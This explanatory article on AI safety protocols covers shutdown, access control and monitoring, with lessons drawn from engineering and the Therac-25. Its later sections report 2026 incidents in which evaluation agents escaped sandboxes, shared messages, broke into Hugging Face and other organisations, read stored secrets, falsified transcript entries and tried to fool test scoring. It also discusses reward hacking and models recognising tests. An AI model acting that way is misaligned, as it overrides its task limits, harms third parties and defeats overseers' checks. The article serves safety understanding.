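# Safety protocols for powerful AI: shutdown, access control and supervised contact

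## What counts as a safety protocol for a powerful AI system?

A safety protocol for an AI system is a set of safeguards and the rules on who applies them, when, and who may lift them. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, stops or limits harm from the system. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malware is a safeguard. It becomes part of a protocol once there are rules on which models must run behind it, who may switch it off for a test, and what the testers must do instead.

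Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a protocol of this kind in August 2026 for outside organisations that test its unreleased models. Under the practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers confirm before every evaluation that the test environment cannot reach the internet, write the permitted targets and actions into the model's instructions, and use a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond them. These ordinary precautions amount to a protocol because the testers commit to them beforehand and are accountable for following them.

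Much of the debate about powerful AI concerns three kinds of safeguard: ways to shut a model down, controls on who can access it and what it can access, and supervision of its interactions with people and other systems. Advocates argue that a capable system without these safeguards is already a hazard, whatever its developers intended.

### The parts of the system

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk. To use them, an operator loads them into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre and runs a service, which is software that receives requests and returns the model's answers. One company may run many copies of the same weights at once,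 in several buildings.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the system in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed. The model is the program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and the system is one or more models plus other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. They note that the boundary is partly a matter of choice, because the same filter against questions about bioweapons can count as part of the system or as a control on it.

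A model alone only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, and the harness is the ordinary software that connects them. Suppose somebody asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a line of text with an instruction to open a certain file, and the harness opens it and sends the contents back as the next input. The model's next output specifies a change, and the loop continues until the job is done or something ends it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the harness is like a stage and the model like an actor who can be replaced by an understudy. He said a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, and that if one company's model stops responding, the harness can send its next request to another company's.

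How much an agent can do depends on its tools and its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. Some agents can also create further agents to handle parts of a task. So a running AI system may be spread across several networked locations, with its weights in one company's data centre, its harness on a customer's machine, and its credentials in use on a third party's servers. Engineers can add a safeguard at any of these points, or forget to add one.

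### From training to release

Most people use a model only after release, when it has its full set of protections. Anthropic's generally released models, for example, run with classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited material in real time. Fortune (2025) compared classifiers to extra security gates. Because classifiers are not part of the model's weights, an operator can remove them without changing the model or any refusals it learned in training.

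Developers train a model in several phases before that point. They first adjust its weights until it predicts text well. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in practice environments, often with tools, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the attempts that score well. A model in this phase is already taking actions on computers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk practice environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch attempts to probe or escape them. At the end of August, some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

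The next stage is evaluation, in which testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, often with the product's usual protections deliberately removed. OpenAI explained in July 2026 that it estimates a model's maximum ability to break into computers by testing it without the classifiers that normally prevent such work. This is reasonable, since a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers, but it means that a model instructed to attack computers runs with fewer protections than a paying customer gets. In one such test, according to OpenAI's technical report, the models lacked the company's deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and its automatic review. Anthropic also gives cyber testers models with reduced safeguards, and it notes that these tests reward persistence in working around obstacles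 and run many thousands of times. Models under test reached real outside systems in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases involving the systems of three organisations. The companies' accounts concern cyber safeguards in cyber tests, and they do not show that every developer removes every protection from every evaluation.

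Companies often use a model internally well before its general release. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for coding and generating data when only certain customers had access. Such use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access. The safeguards for internal use that Anthropic listed in its February 2026 risk report include automatic monitoring of coding sessions and checks on proposed code changes. The session monitoring works offline, however, on records of what the model has already done. By August, Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally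 running agents with weaker protections than it intended, which implies that this had been possible until then.

Developers now tend to release models in steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A partner's version may differ from the public one. For example, Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for the partners who have access to it.

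Company rules first covered the release of models and have since extended to earlier stages. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could not release a model that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", OpenAI also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing overhead of the new controls at 20% during development.

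### Terms from older engineering

Most of the vocabulary comes from trades that handled dangerous equipment long before language models existed. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has occurred or anyone intends it. A table saw with an exposed blade is a hazard even in an empty workshop, because somebody will later start it. The guard that covers the blade is a *safeguard*.

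An *interlock* makes a dangerous step impossible until some condition holds. An industrial press with an interlocked gate will not come down while the gate is open. A *fail-safe* device leaves things safe when it breaks down. On a train with automatic air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A stop command that has to travel over a network is not fail-safe, because it cannot arrive if the network fails.

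The *safe state* is the condition to leave a system in after a stop so that it can do no further harm. For the saw, this is a blade at rest. For a nuclear reactor, it is control rods in and cooling still running, because the rods can end the chain reaction within seconds but the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay. Cutting all power to an older plant, including its pumps and backup supplies, would stop the reaction but let the fuel overheat. An agent that halts in the middle of a job can also leave problems behind, such as a password that still works or a task due to start overnight.

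*Defence in depth* means using several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm. A typical power reactor has metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel around the tubes and a containment building around the vessel. Independence is the hard part, because two barriers that fail from the same cause protect little better than one. Anthropic conceded that in the evaluations that went wrong in 2026, it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

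Two further terms apply to people as well as machines. *Least privilege* means giving a person or an agent only the access the current task needs, and only until the task ends. A laboratory technician's card, for example, opens the room she works in this month but not the store of dangerous cultures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the counterexample of a calendar assistant that acts for one user but can read everybody's meetings. A *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. In the launch centres of American land-based nuclear missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, which protects against a mistake or malice by either one.

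### Four jobs

Safeguards can prevent harm, detect it, stop it or limit it. A locked store prevents harm, a radiation alarm detects it, an emergency button stops it, and a containment building limits what gets out after everything else has failed. Much confusion comes from treating these functions as the same. USA Today found that people use "kill switch" for almost any guardrail that could keep an agent from unwanted action, from cutting the power to studying a model's inner workings to predict its behaviour. In the narrower and more useful sense, a shutdown mechanism is a safeguard that stops a system, whether by ending one process or by cutting a building's power.

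Access control can both prevent harm and limit it. A thief without the right credentials cannot copy the weights, and an agent without a route to the internet cannot use it. If an agent does go wrong, it can damage only what its access covers. Anthropic's changes in 2026 included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and using computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default.

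In supervised contact, a human or automatic monitor watches what the system does while it deals with people or other systems. This is mainly detection, and how well it prevents harm depends heavily on whether the monitor can also intervene. One of Anthropic's new classifiers blocks a suspicious action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person, so it detects, prevents and stops in one step. A reviewer who reads a sample of records the next morning can only detect a problem, and the harm may be complete by then.

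The functions of a safety protocol depend on one another. An off switch does not help an operator who has not noticed a problem, and an alarm does little if nobody on duty has the authority to act on it. Rules have to assign that authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

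### From the off switch to the control problem

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, mentioned an off switch as early as 15 May 1951, in a BBC radio talk about machines that might come to think better than people. In *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) imagined keeping such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected that humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He raised the idea only in passing, introducing it with "even if we could", and was more interested in the humiliation than in whether the switch would work.

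Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines were already faster than people at certain tasks. People need time to understand what a machine is doing, and may understand it only after the machine has finished. An operator with a working switch may therefore "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his nerves don't signal where his limbs are.

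The delay can also last months. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In both cases, a working switch doesn't help because nobody detects the problem in time. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

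Safety therefore depends on either keeping the ability to intervene or getting the purpose right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these approaches capability control and motivation selection. Capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection, as EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines it, tries to influence what the AI wants to do. Shutdown, access control and supervision are forms of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the forms Bostrom describes. Boxing minimises contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits the system's abilities or information, and tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

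According to IEET's summary, Bostrom held that either kind of method has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. The reading guide adds that capability control in particular may only buy time, until somebody less careful builds a system without it. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favourably, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to basic ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Clegg's objection is strongest for a system that runs in one place and whose operators already know that something is wrong. An agent may not run in one place, since its model, harness and credentials can sit on different companies' machines, and Wiener's operator did not yet know that something was wrong.

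## Why is a missing safeguard dangerous if the system means no harm?

Bostrom's distinction between limiting what a system can do and influencing what it wants raises an obvious hope. If developers succeeded at the second, they could perhaps drop the first, and save the money and delay that off switches, access rules and monitors cost. The case against doing so does not assume a hostile machine. It runs in five steps:

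1. Harm needs two things: the system takes a harmful action, and nothing stops the action or contains its effects in time.
2. Malice is only one source of harmful actions. A system may also act on a false belief, pursue a badly specified or impossible task, run under an operator's mistaken settings, or do exactly what a thief or a malicious user asks.
3. A working safeguard makes it less likely that a harmful action ends in harm, whatever the source of the action.
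4. An operator could safely do without safeguards only by knowing that harmful actions will practically never occur. Nobody can establish that at present, partly because nobody can verify a system's intentions.
5. A capable system without safeguards is therefore a hazard, even if it is probably benign, and the hazard grows with what the system can do.

"Hazard" is used here in the engineering sense, in which an exposed saw blade is a hazard even in an empty workshop. The system can be hazardous and still run for years without causing harm, but during those years people are safe only because harmful actions happen to be rare.

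*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI catastrophe requires neither consciousness, hostility nor intent to harm people. It treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any way to recover as separate claims that each need their own evidence. On this view, a model's misbehaviour in one test does not show that a catastrophe would follow, nor is its good behaviour evidence that the barriers around it work.

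Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects most talk of AI catastrophe and gives little credence to claims that AI may be close to consciousness or to acting in its own interests. It still holds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

### Harmful actions without malice

Here, saying that an AI system has a false belief means only that it acts on wrong information about its situation. Suppose someone tells an agent to wipe a test database but gives it the address of the real one. The agent then destroys a company's records while doing its job. Anthropic's evaluation incidents of 2026 were of this general type. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

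That case also involved an operator's mistake, and people disagreed about how much the mistake explained. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument for safeguards holds either way, because a barrier that closed the open connection would have prevented the same intrusions.

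A badly specified task can lead a system to do damage without any ill will, even when its information is accurate. Suppose a manager tells an agent to bring the number of errors in a log down to zero by morning. Deleting the log would satisfy the wording of the instruction. If the errors come from a supplier's faulty machine that the agent can't repair, it can't do what the manager meant, and only illegitimate ways of completing the task remain. Training can make this worse. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

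With theft and misuse, the system's intentions may hardly matter, since the harmful purpose belongs to a person. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves behind the developer's classifiers. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, says he expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed one, whose developer controls all access to it. The study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper thinks developers who use every available layer of protection can make a closed model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so. This is a forecast, but it illustrates how two equally capable models can pose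 quite different risks because of the safeguards around them.

### How much a safeguard can help

A calculation with made-up figures shows how the two conditions for harm combine. Suppose an agent carries out 1 million runs and, for any of the reasons above, attempts something harmful in 1 out of every 10,000. Without safeguards, all 100 attempts go ahead. A safeguard that stops 90% of them lets 10 through. If a second safeguard independently stops 90% of those 10, 1 gets through.

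If *N* is the number of runs, *p* the chance of a harmful attempt in each run, and *m* the share of attempts that each safeguard misses, then the expected number of harmful actions that get through *k* independent safeguards is *N* × *p* × *m*<sup>*k*</sup>. In the example, this is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1² = 1.

Better training would reduce *p*. Making harmful attempts ten times rarer would help exactly as much as adding one 90% safeguard, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer one approach to the other. The two effects multiply, so each independent 90% safeguard still cuts the risk tenfold when the model is well behaved, though from a lower starting point. The remaining benefit may not justify the expense for a model that almost never errs and can do little damage, but it very likely does for one that runs a billion times with access to hospitals or power stations.

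This calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a shared fault lets 5% of attempts past both, perhaps because both rely on the same incorrect list of permitted actions. Five of the 100 attempts now get through because of the fault, and the two safeguards together miss 1% of the other 95, or about one. The total is about 6, six times as many as before. Adding a third safeguard with the same flaw would reduce the total only to about 5.1, whereas cutting the shared fault from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about 2. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore look for common causes of failure before buying another safeguard.

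The calculation also treats harmful attempts as random, which is reasonable for accidents. But a malicious user, or a model trying to avoid its safeguards, would concentrate on the gaps, so a safeguard that stops 90% of accidents might stop far fewer deliberate attempts.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents are one of the best-known reasons for engineers to be wary of multiplying small probabilities together. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), that could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files. AECL and its customers installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

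AECL's earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks to keep the machine from operating dangerously and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. Leveson and Turner write that other companies were making the same choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

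On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the mistake and started the treatment once the screen showed that the beam was ready. The machine shut down, displaying a dose far below the prescribed one and the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's documentation did not explain. Such pauses were common and had only ever caused inconvenience, so she pressed the key to proceed, which Leveson and Turner call the normal response. The patient was in a shielded room with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. The first burst had felt to him like an electric shock, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose he received at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five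 months later of complications from the overdose.

The operator had edited the prescription faster than the program could handle. One part of the software kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another moved the equipment in the beam's path into position for electrons. Nothing checked that the two matched. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, then worked with the operator to reproduce the error message, and they found that fast typing triggered it.

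The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no goals that better training could have improved. It injured patients because its software failed and it had too few safeguards to protect them from that failure.

The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed patients in Tyler, but there it was only a nuisance, because protective circuits that the newer machine lacked kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 for teaching, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started work, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and then to the programming error.

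A missing safeguard can contribute to an accident even though an absence cannot start one. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation safety, makes a related criticism of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written as if a system's characteristics could inevitably produce an accident. The essay is right that events must also set the accident off, and in Tyler those events were a quick correction and a few keystrokes. But students in Chicago triggered the same fault repeatedly without hurting anyone, because their machine had the protective circuits that Tyler's lacked. The missing circuits mattered in the sense that a safety engineer cares about, since having them would have changed the outcome. Leveson and Turner add that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. The argument here requires only that a missing safeguard can be one of several contributing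 factors.

The Therac-25 also shows why repairing the known fault isn't enough. In January 1987, a different software defect caused another overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety, and it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. The company also added a circuit that detects unsafe radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. As Leveson and Turner explain, this circuit protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It works without anyone having to find the bug first, which is perhaps the most useful property a safeguard can have around an AI model, since even the model's developers only partly understand its inner workings.

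### When safeguards create new problems

The accidents also support one of the better objections to safeguards, that they make people complacent. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL modified its machines and announced that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a patient in Yakima developed stripes of reddened skin after treatment. Looking for a cause, the staff considered the design of the trays that shaped the beam and X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that because the manufacturer had installed additional safety devices, they did not believe she had received an overdose. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL reached its figure by multiplying the failure rate of one small switch by those of other interlocks, without including the software.

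Safeguards can make people complacent, and a large claimed improvement can make this worse. But the staff in Yakima were relying on an unsupported number. The safety devices had not addressed the fault that injured the patient, and nobody had shown that they did. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, recommends a different standard of evidence and cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only statements that inspectors can verify by observation, measurement or testing, and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average until it introduced the programme after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. In the following 54 years, it lost none that the programme covered. This record shows that an organisation can keep strict safeguards for decades without growing careless about them. It does not prove that the rule about evidence made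 the difference, because other improvements may have contributed.

Perrow developed a more fundamental objection after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) bases it on two features of a technology. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow argues that when a technology has both, a major accident is almost inevitable however hard people try to prevent it. More warnings and safeguards are a poor remedy because they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary of the book gives the example of Chernobyl, where the operators were testing a new safety system and the test helped cause the meltdown.

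AI agents seem to fit Perrow's description fairly well. An agent can act faster than a human reviewer can read, and its model, harness, monitors and credentials may interact in ways that none of their designers planned. A monitor that ends a task halfway through can leave a customer's database broken. An administrator's account that exists only to stop the agent is one more account an intruder could steal.

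Safety engineers accept much of this but are less fatalistic. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which draws many of its examples from aerospace, credits Perrow with recognising the difficulty but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with it. In Leveson's systems approach, safety depends on how hardware, software, people and rules work together. Software that is harmless in one machine can kill in another, as happened with the Therac-20 and Therac-25. Leveson therefore recommends that designers identify the dangerous states of the whole system early and build in protection against them, instead of adding alarms at the end. They should also make it easy to put the system into a safe state and hard to take it out of one.

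The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Perrow's warning applies most to safeguards that are themselves complicated or that share parts with the thing they guard. The single-pulse circuit on the Therac-25 was fairly simple and didn't depend on the software that chose the dose. Among AI safeguards, a network with no route to the outside is more like that circuit than a second language model assigned to judge the first one's intentions. Even if Perrow is entirely right, his argument favours simpler and slower systems, and in some cases not building the system at all. It doesn't favour running a dangerous system without protection, because an unprotected agent is still complex and fast.

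### The price of restraint

Safeguards also stop actions that should go ahead, and this drawback is easy to underestimate when harmful actions are rare. In the illustrative example, suppose the first safeguard catches 90 of the 100 harmful attempts but also interrupts 1% of the agent's almost 1 million harmless runs. That is about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for every harmful action the safeguard prevents. People who face so many false alarms will soon learn to press the key to proceed, as the operator in Tyler had.

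Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes this trade-off in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. He explains that, despite months of work on the classifiers, the company's biology safeguards must block a significant number of legitimate requests if they are to miss very few dangerous ones. Biologists joke about the restrictions, and competitors use them as a selling point. Amodei, a biologist himself, calls this frustrating but thinks the policy is right. In other settings, a refusal can do direct harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company considers it a failure when a model declines to engage with a user in a suicidal crisis. If a test only counts refusals, a model could get an excellent score without helping anyone.

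Regulators of the Therac-25 faced the same problem. In February 1987, the FDA asked the manufacturer, AECL, to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment until it was fixed, but allowed exceptions for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner see no simple answer to when a device that also saves lives should be forbidden, and regard the question as partly ethical and political. Safeguards can block beneficial uses, which is a good reason to choose them carefully and to measure both their false alarms and their misses. It is a weaker reason to have none, because a false alarm usually causes a delay, while some of the harms that safeguards prevent are permanent.

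Restraint may also wrong the AI system itself. If a system has interests of its own, constant monitoring, confinement and shutdown could harm them. The *Breakthrough Journal* article questions that premise, and readers who share its doubts can set the objection aside. But even if the premise is true, it doesn't make every safeguard wrong. Surgeons and airline pilots have interests, and they accept checklists, recorders and colleagues who can step in because other people's lives depend on their work. The objection is stronger against deleting a system's weights, which may take everything from it, than against blocking one dangerous action, which takes little. Operators who consider AI interests a serious possibility therefore have a reason to prefer reversible stops and to keep the weights of retired models.

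### Relying on good intentions

An aligned system, meaning one whose goals are those its developers intended, can still need restraint. It can have the wrong database address, and a thief can retrain it. An aligned agent might even benefit from a safeguard, since blocking an accidental deletion serves its own goals.

Knowing whether a system is aligned is also difficult. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the tests. As Christiano describes, penalizing cheating sometimes produces subtler cheating, which would make the results look better whether or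 not the model's goals had improved.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across most situations and that its tests have missed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour. Two of the supporting claims individually reach only "somewhat unlikely". Combining such claims is like stacking safeguards, in that several can fail for the same reason. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and if they do, several of the reassuring results could be wrong together.

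Besides citing good intentions, the report argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would mitigate some of the harm. But it rates successful mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if a model is misaligned across most situations and nobody detects it. Anthropic's confidence about that scenario therefore depends heavily on its being rare, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

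METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. This was their best guess, and their main reason differed from Anthropic's. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

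Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review is therefore an informed assessment of the company's argument, not an independent inspection of its models. Even so, the review changes what the low rating means. If a model is safe mainly because it could not carry out a catastrophe, a more capable replacement may be unsafe even if its goals are no worse.

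Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. The direction of change is still a concern. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to company data than the October review, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer that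 relies on its models' limits may therefore not know when the models have passed them, and will need safeguards that already work by then.

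## What happened in 2026 when capable agents ran without enough safeguards?

During 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted on real computer systems that nobody had meant them to access. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests with the usual protections switched off. The organisations later published accounts of the agents' tasks, the systems they reached, and how long it took to notice and stop them. Most of what is known about these incidents therefore comes from the organisations responsible for the agents.

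### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers that protect the public version. The other was an unreleased research model that it had trained to persist at hard problems and to work in teams. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, in isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

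OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, so many of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents got around their isolation and began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents thought they were doing. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a shortcut to the flags. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of each run and reject any flag that an agent had not earned in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had. They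 broke into another company largely to learn how to fool the check they expected. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding published solutions, but both explanations describe agents trying to cheat on a test.

The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had several chances to intervene beforehand. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

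On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept it until the volume of their activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

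OpenAI did fix a flaw in early July, but the agents found a different one, and the company had not added a safeguard that would work whichever flaw they used. The makers of the Therac-25 had made a similar mistake when they repaired the fault they had found and put the machine back into use.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used an account and a test application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

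Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, but the alert concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public on 21 July.

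Shutting down the agents and related models took at least ten days. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic.

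According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few wrote that the attack was unethical and did not take part.

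These counts are probably the most reliable part of the public record, but the inquiry behind them was narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, which left out how well its safeguards had worked and how well it had responded. The three investigators spent six days on the premises and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small.

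The investigators' work therefore supports the account of what the agents did in July. The account of the missed warnings and the slow shutdown comes from OpenAI itself, but there is little reason to doubt it, since it reflects badly on the company. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

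### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, it had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run was in April. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but had still not managed to reach one of the organisations when it published its findings on 30 July.

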